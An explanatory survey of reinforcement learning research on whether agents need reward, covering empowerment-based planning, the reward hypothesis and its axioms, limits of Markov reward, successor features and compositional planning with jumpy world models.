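# Planning and valuing without accumulated reward: composable plans and intrinsic motivation in agents

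## Background: reward, planning and four meanings of "reward-free"

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn from experience to choose well. In the standard account, the agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and choosing well means maximising the sum of these rewards over time. Designers specify the task by choosing the rewards. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, while a robot in a maze might receive −1 for every step it spends inside. Most of the field assumes that any goal can be expressed as maximising such a sum, an assumption known as the reward hypothesis.

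Some researchers doubt that agents need a reward signal at all. They propose agents that plan by working out which goals they can reach, join stored plans into longer ones, and judge a situation by how much it lets them do. Papers in this line often carry the label "reward-free", but so do papers that keep reward almost everywhere, which makes the debate hard to follow from titles alone. Both groups use the same basic mathematics.

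### An errand and its decision process

The running example is a small errand in which an agent must fetch a key and then open a locked door. Its water lasts six steps, including any on which it makes no progress, and in the basic version it cannot refill. If the door is still shut when the sixth step ends, the errand has failed. Moves sometimes go wrong, so the agent cannot be sure how long either leg will take. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) works through a larger problem of this kind. A honey badger must carry honey and flowers to a friend beyond a mountain range. It needs a key for the door in the pass, and it dies of thirst unless it drinks at a lake on the way. A sleeping bear guards the key and would wake at the smell of honey or flowers, so the badger must get the key first.

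A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to include everything that bears on what happens next. For the errand it has three parts: where the agent stands, whether it holds the key, and how much water it has left. Without the water the description would fall short, because two agents on the same spot with the same key could face quite different prospects. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping north. The transition probability

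P(s′ | s, a)

is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s (the upright bar reads "given"). This chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. That is the Markov property. A policy is the agent's way of acting, written

π(a | s),

the probability that it picks action a when it finds itself in state s. Many policies put all the probability on a single action.

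Add a reward r(s, a) for each state and action, and the result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent's problem:

M = (S, A, P, r),

a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities and the reward. To compare two courses of action, the agent needs one total for each stream of rewards. Discounting supplies it by shrinking later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

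The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 instead of growing without limit. Problems with a fixed last step don't need discounting.

The value function gives the total that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ],

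where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. For the best possible policy, the values of neighbouring states obey the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. A state's value is the reward for the best action available there, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. A planner can solve the equation by starting with any guess, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the next guess, and repeating until the values settle. If a designer rewards only the opening of the door, value spreads backward from the door, one step per round, until it reaches the start. However, the method has to visit every state, and each additional variable, such as a second key or the agent's temperature, multiplies the number of states.

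### World models, options and bits

An agent usually doesn't know the true transition probabilities at the start. Its world model is its estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and the simplest way to build one is to act many times and count the outcomes. As the term is used here, a world model covers facts about things like keys, doors and water, but not how desirable any state is. The model can also be wrong. If it is missing a shortcut, the agent will keep taking the longer route unless something prompts it to try actions it has neglected.

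Planning one small step at a time becomes laborious over long stretches. An option is a stored policy with a rule for when it stops:

o = (π, β),

where β(s) is the probability of stopping in state s. "Fetch the key" could be one option and "go to the door" another. The agent starts an option, follows its policy until the option stops, and picks the next, so that a plan for the errand has two large steps in place of several small ones. Ringstrom and Schrater take the idea from a framework that Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in 1999. Options do not remove reward by themselves. The ordinary way to plan with them predicts two things about each: how much reward it will collect and in which state it will end.

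The other tool comes from information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picture a panel of four buttons connected to lamps in another room. If each button lights a lamp of its own, and somebody presses all four equally often, an observer in the other room learns which of the four it was each time: two bits get through. If every button lights the same lamp, nothing gets through. Nor does anything if the lamps come on at random whatever one presses, however lively the display. Mutual information covers all of these cases:

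I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the action, S′ the outcome, and H the entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second how uncertain they remain once one knows the action. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) call these terms diversity and uncertainty in *Agent-centric learning*. The score is high only when the outcomes are both numerous and predictable from the action.

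How much gets through also depends on how the sender uses the buttons. Suppose two of the four share a lamp. Pressing all four equally often then sends 1.5 bits per press, but pressing each of the duplicates half as often as the other two, so that the three lamps come on equally often, sends about 1.58. Channel capacity is the most that any such pattern of use can achieve:

C = max I(A; S′), over all ways p(a) of distributing the presses.

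If the buttons are the agent's actions and the lamps are its later states, researchers call the capacity empowerment.

### What "reward-free" can mean

"Reward-free" can mean four things, and participants in this debate differ in which they claim. It can mean that an agent receives no outside reward while it learns, that its planner contains no reward, or that its aims come from something other than reward. In its broadest sense, it means that the agent does not maximise any scalar (a single number).

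In the theory of reinforcement learning, "reward-free" usually refers to learning without outside reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the agent's work into two phases. In the first, the agent explores for a number of fixed-length episodes and records its states and actions without seeing any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one designed by an adversary, and must compute a nearly optimal policy for it from the recorded data alone. The same data must suffice for any number of further reward functions. The motive is that engineers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and collecting new experience after every revision is wasteful.

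Both phases still rely heavily on reward. To cover the states well, the exploration algorithm takes every pairing of a state with a time step, assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 for everything else, and runs an existing reward-maximising method on each of these artificial tasks. It then collects data by following the resulting policies, picked at random, and the planning phase builds a world model from that data by counting transitions. The guarantee ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect the total reward. Jin and colleagues prove that preparing for every reward function at once requires a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states, whereas learning for one reward function fixed in advance requires growth only in proportion to the number of states. With a thousand states,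 preparing for every reward function therefore takes roughly a thousand times as many episodes, ignoring constants.

Other papers use "reward-free" in much the same way. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) keeps the two phases, and its exploring agent also follows a reward that the algorithm computes itself. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the term to any exploration that ignores outside reward when choosing actions, whether the agent explores blindly or out of something like curiosity. The aim is still current, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists, among the abilities that a lifelong learner should show, acquiring reusable skills before receiving the task reward that makes them useful.

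Ringstrom and Schrater go further and replace the reward r in the decision process with two functions. A goal function gives the probability that a state and action complete the goal, and a constraint function gives the probability that they do not break a constraint. From these the planner computes feasibility, the probability of completing the goal without first breaking a constraint. For the errand, that would be the probability of opening the door before the water runs out. The planner still solves a Bellman equation, but it passes probabilities backward from state to state instead of sums of rewards. Part of their case is that feasibility is interpretable. A value of 0.5 might mean an even chance of immediate success or a certain success that discounting has cut in half, while a feasibility of 0.5 always means an even chance of completing the goal without first breaking a constraint.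 They also keep a table of where and when each option will end, called its option kernel, and use these tables to join plans together.

None of this explains why the agent should care about the door. Someone still had to specify the goal, just as they would have had to specify a reward. Ringstrom and Schrater themselves point out that the old question of where rewards come from now applies to goals and constraints.

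In their account of where an agent's aims come from, the agent ranks plans by empowerment gain, which is its empowerment at the end of a plan minus its empowerment at the start. It computes both from its own world model. A key is worth having because of what the agent can do with it. Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, had already described a similar "self-preserving" agent, which chooses goals for the control they will leave it with and so avoids internal states that amount to death. The designer decided that the agent should seek empowerment, but did not assign scores to the door, the key or the water.

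Intrinsic motivation is the general name for objectives that an agent computes from its own model or experience, without a score from a task designer. Zhou and colleagues mention the search for novelty, progress in modelling the environment, and competence at goals the agent sets for itself. They point out that these methods add to the outside reward or replace it, but the agent still maximises a scalar reward. That seems right, because a curiosity bonus that an agent sums over time is a reward signal even if the agent computes it itself.

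Their own proposal has the same structure. One component, the "curator", maintains a library of reusable programs, which in their example are musical patterns such as an arpeggio. Its intrinsic reward is the empowerment of the library, defined as the channel capacity between the edits the curator could make and the libraries that would result. A second component, the "executor", uses the library to earn ordinary outside reward for reproducing a target melody. Zhou and colleagues therefore use empowerment as a reward, while Ringstrom and Schrater use it to replace reward, so knowing that an agent uses empowerment is not enough to tell which kind of agent it is.

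These designs give little support to the claim that an agent maximises no scalar at all, because Ringstrom and Schrater's rules for choosing actions and plans each maximise a single number. In every state, their planner takes an action with the highest feasibility, using expected time only to break ties. Among plans, it chooses the one with the largest expected empowerment gain.

A forum post that shares its title with Ringstrom's 2022 paper, *Reward is not necessary*, nevertheless draws the stronger conclusion. It presents the paper as refuting a belief common in AI safety circles, that the ideal limit of agency is expected utility maximisation, which means assigning a number to every possible outcome and choosing the option with the best average. One commenter objected that rewards and utilities are different concepts, so showing that agents don't need rewards doesn't show that they don't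 need utilities. The poster replied that an agent that always seeks empowerment cannot be represented as maximising a quantity over its lifetime, because adding up empowerment over time gives no sensible total. The poster cited a passage in which Ringstrom contrasts two ways of treating money in a video game, as an ever-growing sum of reward or as a state capped at 999.

That passage gives a reason not to represent money as a running total, but it does not apply to utility, because a utility function need not add anything up over time. A utility function can rank final states or whole histories, and a rule that always picks the plan with the largest gain already ranks plans by a number. The commenter therefore has the stronger argument. An agent that maximises no scalar would have to choose differently, for instance by accepting any plan that meets a fixed standard without ranking the acceptable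 ones.

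## The case that reward is enough

A utility function can rank whole histories in any order. The reward hypothesis holds, more specifically, that they can be ranked by summing a reward, a number received at each step. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, proposed it in 2004. In Sutton's words, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of such a reward.

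If he were right that every goal is a reward to maximise, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. This conclusion relies on the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesizes that an agent pursuing a single reward in a complicated world would develop perception, planning, language and the rest of intelligence because it needs them to get more reward. This is a bolder claim than the earlier one by Sutton, a coauthor, about which goals people can write down as reward, and either claim could be true while the other is false.

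### One simple signal in a rich world

"Reward is enough" uses as its main example a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To eat well, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. Planning and memory need no separate reward, because a squirrel without them would go hungry.

On this view, an agent develops its abilities because the world is difficult, so the choice of reward matters less than one might expect. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. At first it only needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To keep increasing its total, it might have to understand the tides, build tools, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company.

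An engineer can also produce an ability by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving an agent a reward for each object it names correctly. Silver and colleagues think the indirect route gives a fuller version of the ability. Engineers usually train an image classifier to make as few errors as possible on labelled pictures. But mistaking a crocodile for a log matters more to a swimmer than to a walker, and taking a second look uses time and energy. An agent that maximises reward has to take both into account. The same applies to generalisation. A fruit-eating animal may find a new tree every day, get hurt, or live through a drought, and its life isn't divided into labelled tasks. It will eat less if it can't apply old experience to new situations.

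The game of Go shows why engineers like the idea. Researchers used to work separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and struggled to combine the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero had a single reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. It learned these abilities together, found new opening sequences, and played safe when ahead. The same algorithm then learned chess and shogi. Its designers had to define winning, which is far easier than defining a good shape on the board. Where success is hard to define, a person can supply the reward with a thumbs-up. An agent trained this way also learns from its own attempts, so it can go beyond what people have done. Silver and colleagues remark that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

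The argument is strongest for a perfect reward maximiser. If no agent can do well in a certain world without planning, then an agent that does well there must plan. Silver and colleagues conjecture, but do not guarantee, that a learning agent would reach that level in a reasonable time. Their evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robotic gripping, which they concede are far narrower than the natural world.

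The argument also isn't specific to reward, because an agent with only a goal function would need many of the same abilities to reach a remote goal in the same world. But reward can give feedback along the way, and Silver and colleagues hold that learning from a very long or endless stream of experience is impossible without such feedback. For a reward-free design, this objection matters more than the squirrel example.

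### The preferences that a reward can express

Sutton's hypothesis is easier to settle, because mathematicians can work on it once its terms are exact. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. Since chance plays a part, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of history A or history B. They then ask when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, can reproduce those preferences. It can do so exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

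- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when a coin decides between each of them and the same third outcome C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
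- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Together they guarantee a utility function u over histories, which a designer could use to define a kind of reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history so far. Calculating this reward might require a perfect memory of everything that had happened, but the temporal axiom makes that memory unnecessary.

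Write t·A for the history A with the step t in front of it. In terms of utility, the temporal axiom then reads

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Suppose that A is a good dinner, B is a plain one, and t is an hour's wait with γ(t) = 1. A fair coin decides what the agent gets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Good dinner late | wait, then the good dinner | the plain dinner at once |
| Plain dinner late | wait, then the plain dinner | the good dinner at once |

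Each bet offers an even chance of each dinner and an even chance of waiting. The bets differ only in which dinner the wait delays, and with γ(t) = 1 the agent is indifferent between them. An agent that wants its good dinner early prefers the bet that delays the worse one, but it can still satisfy the axiom with a smaller γ(t). If waiting halves how much it cares about the choice of dinner, then γ(t) = 0.5, and it is indifferent between the bets when the coin lands heads with probability 2/3.

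Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for every step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where h is the rest of the history, the empty history is worth 0, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected u. The reward is unique apart from its scale, and they give an efficient algorithm for constructing it from the preferences.

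The discount here can change from step to step. A discount of 1 everywhere gives a plain total, and a fixed number below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A discount of 0 ends an episode, so nothing afterwards counts. In the errand with the key and the door, the discount could be 1 on ordinary steps and 0 on the step when the door opens or the water runs out. The preferences determine these numbers, so the designer can't choose them freely. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) includes a related result that reward alone may not be enough, and that the agent may also need a "reward multiplier". Strictly speaking, the agent therefore needs two signals, unless the designer keeps track of past discounts and applies them to each reward before giving it to the agent.

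Some reasonable goals break the axioms. A person who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates completeness. Limits on averages violate independence. For example, a delivery firm might want to earn as much as it can while keeping late parcels to 10% on average. Its fast plan earns 10 but delivers 15% late, so the firm prefers its steady plan, which earns 8 and delivers 5% late. Suppose a coin flip now decides each morning between the chosen plan and a slow plan that earns 5 and never delivers late. Mixed with the slow plan, the fast plan averages 7.5% late, which is within the limit, and earns 7.5, while the steady plan earns only 6.5. The firm now prefers the fast plan, and no single reward can represent this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show why decision processes with constraints on expected totals fall outside the theorem.

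### A task that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, looked for cases where reward fails in ordinary decision processes. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can instruct a learner, Bob, only through reward. Alice might specify her task by listing the policies she would accept. The reward captures the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

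One of their examples uses only two states and two actions. The states are two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button. The agent starts in room 1 and moves to the other room after every press. Its task is to press a different colour in each room, and Alice doesn't mind which room gets which colour.

A Markov reward can depend only on the room and the colour. Let x be the reward for a press in room 1 and y the reward for a press in room 2. A policy that always presses colour a in room 1 and colour b in room 2 has the value

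V(a, b) = (xₐ + γ y_b) / (1 − γ²).

Each room contributes its own separate term, so whatever rewards Alice picks,

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue).

For both acceptable policies to be better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which is impossible under any Markov reward.

The right button in room 2 depends on which button the agent pressed in room 1. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the temporal axiom, which lets an earlier step weaken the preference between two continuations but not reverse it. Here, the choice in room 1 reverses it.

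*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies exactly which sets of policies can be the full set of optimal policies under a Markov reward. Each state must have its own list of optimal actions, and the set must include every policy that always chooses from those lists. A Markov reward therefore cannot make only the policies that "always go in the same direction" optimal, because going north in one place and east in another would also be optimal. It also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy.

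Abel and colleagues also tested how often such failures occur. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Since people don't choose tasks at random, the experiment doesn't measure how often a designer would run into the problem, but it makes the two-room example hard to dismiss as a rare exception. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

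The usual reply is to give the agent a better description of its state. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) repaired the counterexample this way in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. In the two rooms, designers only need to add the colour of the last press to the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the next press is a different colour. The reward is then Markov, and the agent alternates as Alice wanted. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, automates this kind of repair. The designer writes rewards as logical formulas about the past, and an algorithm adds the necessary memory to the state.

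But remembering ten more yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states, and the planner's work, by 1,024. Under Jin and colleagues' bound, which is quadratic in the number of states, preparing for every possible reward would then take about a million times as many episodes. Somebody also has to know which facts are worth remembering. An agent that remembered its whole history would never be in the same state twice, so it could learn little by repetition unless it treated similar histories alike.

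Alice could instead use two rewards, one counting red presses and the other blue, and require a minimum of each. This captures the task without any memory. According to Bowling and colleagues, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards can express strictly more than a single reward can. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) also object to using a single number in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues. However, a goal with several rewards breaks at least one of the axioms, much as the delivery firm's goal did.

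### Where these researchers stand in 2025 and 2026

David Abel, who worked on both the expressivity paper and the theorem, now wants researchers to consider other ways of describing goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) name three habits of the field: modelling environments more carefully than agents, treating learning as finished once a solution is found, and assuming the reward hypothesis. They would abandon the first two, but they credit reward with many of the field's best results and ask only for a "nuanced approach" to it. They worry that designers accept the five axioms without noticing. For example, anyone who writes down a reward has to put a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They suggest also considering constraints, logical goals and open-ended goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under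 Evolutionary Light* (2025) continues the discussion with ideas from evolution and theories of the origin of life.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers can mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences over behaviour. This supports Ringstrom and Schrater's complaint that values are hard to interpret. But Abel and Ho observe that much of the history of reward has more to do with computational convenience than with what reward can express. A richer language for goals might not suit the Bellman equation as Markov rewards do.

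Silver and Sutton continue to rely on reward and now ask where it should come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience, whereas earlier systems learned mostly from human data. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they date the new era from 2024 and AlphaProof. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising with a formal proof checker.

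The essay favours "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action instead of someone's opinion of it. *Learning from experience* (2026) gives the examples of using exam results instead of a teacher's assessment, and measured carbon dioxide instead of a consultant's feedback. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* reports that agents would also design their own reward functions, which would change over time and match real-world signals to a user's wishes. Such reward functions are quite different from one fixed signal such as winning at Go. Choosing whether heart rate or exam results should count for a particular user is already a decision about goals, and any measurement can fail to match what the user cares about, which leaves room for reward hacking.

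### Writing a goal down and building an agent

The claim that people can write every goal as a reward is a theorem if the five axioms hold, but it is false without conditions. The two rooms are a counterexample when the state is fixed, and the delivery firm's preferences would violate independence no matter how much the agent remembered.

Neither result settles whether reward is a good way to build an agent. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* describes a reward for any policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. The agent receives 1 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other. This reward expresses the goal perfectly but is little help to the designer, who must already know what the agent should do in every state. It also explains little, because anyone could construct such a reward afterwards for whatever the agent did. Hunger is a better explanation of a squirrel's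 behaviour because it is much simpler than the behaviour and suggests what the squirrel would do if its food moved.

Conversely, the claim in *Reward is enough* could hold where the reward hypothesis fails. It requires only some reward that is demanding enough in a rich world, such as a reward for collecting pebbles, even if other goals can't be expressed as rewards. An agent that acquired the same abilities faster or more reliably without reward would be better evidence against the claim.

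Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will work in before she can choose his reward. This result may matter more to an engineer with a particular task.

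## Keeping reward but separating it from the world model

Ringstrom and Schrater remove reward from the planner altogether. Many researchers take a middle position: the agent learns predictions and skills without reward, then uses a reward to choose among them when it is given a task. Most of what an agent learns about a building stays true when its task changes from finding the kitchen to finding the exit, so the agent shouldn't have to start learning again.

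Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration partly achieves this, but their agent has to solve a full planning problem for every new reward. An agent that stores predictions about its future has less to compute when it is given a new reward. How much it can then do depends on what the predictions contain.

### One table, several rewards

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that tend to follow it. For a fixed policy, it is a table of occupancies:

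S(s, s′) = P(s₀ = s′) + γP(s₁ = s′) + γ²P(s₂ = s′) + …

The agent starts in s, and sₜ is its state after t steps. Each entry is therefore the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose a path leads from a camp past a lake to a door. The agent's policy is to move on by one place per step and stay at the door once it gets there. With γ at 0.5, the table is:

| Starting from | Camp | Lake | Door |
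|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent starts at the camp, which counts as 1. It reaches the lake one step later, which counts as 0.5, and is at the door from the second step onwards, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5.

To value a reward, the agent multiplies each entry in a row by the reward for that place and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ S(s, s′) r(s′)

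If every step at the door earns 1, the camp, lake and door are worth 0.5, 1 and 2. If every step at the lake earns 2 instead, the camp, lake and door are worth 1, 2 and 0. The same table gives both sets of values. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent can change its reward function without learning a new value function, and it doesn't need to simulate the future when it acts.

However, the table describes only one policy. An agent with a reward at the lake should stop there, which would make the lake worth 4 and the camp worth 2. The table gives half those values because its policy always walks on. The table also depends on the world staying the same. If a landslide closes the path beyond the lake, the rows for the camp and the lake are both wrong, and the agent can't correct them immediately. *Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (2023)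 uses this weakness to argue for building the table from a world model. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a general trade-off in which storing the answers to certain questions makes them quick to look up, but the agent can answer only those questions accurately.

### Blending skills

A table with a row and a column for every state is impossible for a robot with a camera. Successor features replace the columns with a short list of features φ(s), such as whether the agent is drinking, standing in mud or opening a door. The agent predicts the discounted total of each feature under a policy, written ψ(s). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of the predictions:

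r(s) = w · φ(s), so V(s) = w · ψ(s)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A new task is then a new list of weights w, as long as the features cover what matters. For example, no choice of weights can reward warmth if no feature measures temperature.

The agent still needs a policy that suits the new weights. Generalised policy improvement builds one from several stored policies. For each available action, the agent works out how much reward it would get by taking that action and then following each stored policy forever. It then takes the action with the highest value. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) restates the guarantee that, if these values are exact, the new policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state.

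That guarantee can be of little use, because the method compares policies but doesn't consider following one and then another. Suppose that in the errand with the key and the locked door, the agent knows one policy that fetches the key and then stands still, and another that walks to the door and waits. Only opening the door earns a reward. Neither policy alone opens the door from the starting state, so both have a value of 0 there and the agent has no reason to fetch the key.

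The option keyboard, which Ringstrom and Schrater compare to their own method, adds a way to use skills in sequence. Each list of weights blends existing skills into a new one, much as a set of keys makes a chord. For example, a positive weight on drinking and a negative weight on mud define a skill for reaching water by a dry route. Generalised policy improvement supplies a policy for this skill without further training, but the agent must still use the task's reward to train a higher-level policy that chooses which skill to use and when.

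Forward-backward representations do without the designer's list of features. The agent learns a whole family of policies, each labelled by a vector z, together with two functions F and B such that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

approximates how often policy z will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Policy z always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. When a reward arrives, the agent averages r(s′)B(s′) over its data, and the result is the z of the policy to use. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for that reward. In practice the vectors have a limited length, so the agent blurs rewards that depend on fine detail. The method also turns each reward into a single policy. It can solve the errand only if one policy in the family already fetches the key and goes on to the door.

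### Joining predictions with a random stop

To join two policies, the agent has to predict where the first will leave it. An occupancy adds up visits over the whole future and doesn't single out a moment at which the next policy could take over. Thakoor and colleagues solve this by imagining that the policy stops at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance of finding the agent in s′ when it stops is

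m(s′ | s, a) = (1 − γ) [P(s₁ = s′) + γP(s₂ = s′) + γ²P(s₃ = s′) + …]

This is the occupancy of all future states, rescaled to sum to 1. The numbers that measured visits then give probabilities for a single future state, and another policy can start from that state.

On the path from the camp, with γ at 0.5, the agent stops after one step half the time and is then at the lake. Otherwise it has reached the door. Now add a policy that walks back towards the camp and stays there. If that policy starts at the lake, the agent is certain to be at the camp when it stops, and if it starts at the door, the agent is equally likely to be at the lake or the camp. An agent that walks out and then back, stopping at random each time, therefore ends at the camp with probability

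0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

and at the lake with probability 0.25. It can work this out without ever having tried the combination.

Janner and colleagues had already chained together predictions from a single policy. Thakoor and colleagues prove that predictions from different policies can be chained too, and that an agent with a model of each policy can value any sequence that switches between them at random times, without further learning. The agent can then include whole sequences in generalised policy improvement. In the errand, "key, then door" has a positive value, so the agent now has a reason to fetch the key. The guarantee still holds if the collection also contains the remainder of every sequence, so if it includes "key, then door", it must also include "door". Thakoor and colleagues report better results than ordinary generalised policy improvement on a difficult simulated control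 task.

### Jumpy world models

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, developed this idea into a planner for simulated robots. They observed that policies pretrained on large, unlabelled datasets can handle many tasks without further training but often fail at long ones.

The model takes the robot's state, an action, a policy and a discount rate, and generates a state the robot might be in when the policy stops. It is "jumpy" because it skips the steps in between. A higher discount rate means a longer jump. In the experiments, each policy aims for a particular state, so choosing a subgoal amounts to choosing a policy.

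The model learns from recorded movements, without any reward or new interaction. It generates a prediction by starting with random noise and shifting it gradually until it becomes a state, a technique that engineers also use to generate images. The training target comes from a Bellman equation with states in place of rewards:

m(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[ m(· | s′, a′) ]

With probability 1 − γ, the policy stops after one step, and the training target is the next state in the recording. Otherwise the policy continues, and the target is the model's own prediction from that next state and the policy's next action, a′. Because a′ comes from the policy rather than the recording, the same recordings can train predictions about many policies, including ones that did not produce the recordings.

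The model learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can build up over long jumps. Farebrother and colleagues therefore also train it to make a long jump agree with a shorter jump followed by a long one. They apply this consistency rule to a quarter of the training examples for mazes and an eighth of those for handling cubes.

To value a plan with two policies, the planner needs to know how much of the future belongs to each. Let α be the chance of switching to the second policy at each step, and let β = γ(1 − α). The weights are

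w₁ = (1 − γ) / (1 − β) and w₂ = (γ − β) / (1 − β)

The planner generates a state S₁ by jumping with the first policy at discount rate β, then a state S₂ by jumping from S₁ with the second policy at discount rate γ. The plan's value is the average of

[w₁ r(S₁) + w₂ r(S₂)] / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and a one-in-nine chance of switching, β is 0.8 and each policy gets a weight of 0.5. Longer sequences work the same way, and each policy can have its own chance of switching. The planner uses reward only to score candidate sequences of subgoals. It generates 256 candidates in the mazes and 1,024 for the cubes, starts on the one with the best score, and plans again along the way.

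The tests come from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. In some, a four-legged "ant" has to reach a place in a medium, large or giant maze. In others, a robot arm has to move between one and four cubes. Farebrother and colleagues tried five kinds of policy, some that imitate the recordings and some that learned to reach goals by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for three of them, first for the policy alone and then with planning, averaged over three training runs:

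| Task | Simple imitation | Contrastive reinforcement learning | Hierarchical imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 18% → 73% | 84% → 90% | 78% → 92% |
| Giant maze | 0% → 3% | 16% → 29% | 42% → 79% |
| Two cubes | 15% → 97% | 2% → 50% | 76% → 77% |
| Four cubes | 0% → 76% | 0% → 39% | 24% → 67% |

Planning helped in nearly every case, but how often a policy succeeded alone was a poor guide to how useful it was in a plan. With two cubes, planning moved simple imitation from far behind hierarchical imitation to well ahead of it. In the giant maze, planning couldn't rescue the policies that never succeeded alone. Farebrother and colleagues inconsistently report hierarchical imitation's success without planning on four cubes, as 24% in one table and 34% in another, but planning improves on either number by a wide margin.

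On the long tasks, the planner also outperformed simpler uses of prediction. Its success rate was on average 89% higher, in relative terms, than that of generalised policy improvement, and 201% higher than that of planning one action at a time with an ordinary world model. This comparison is the best evidence that joining policies helps, because the network design and training method were the same throughout.

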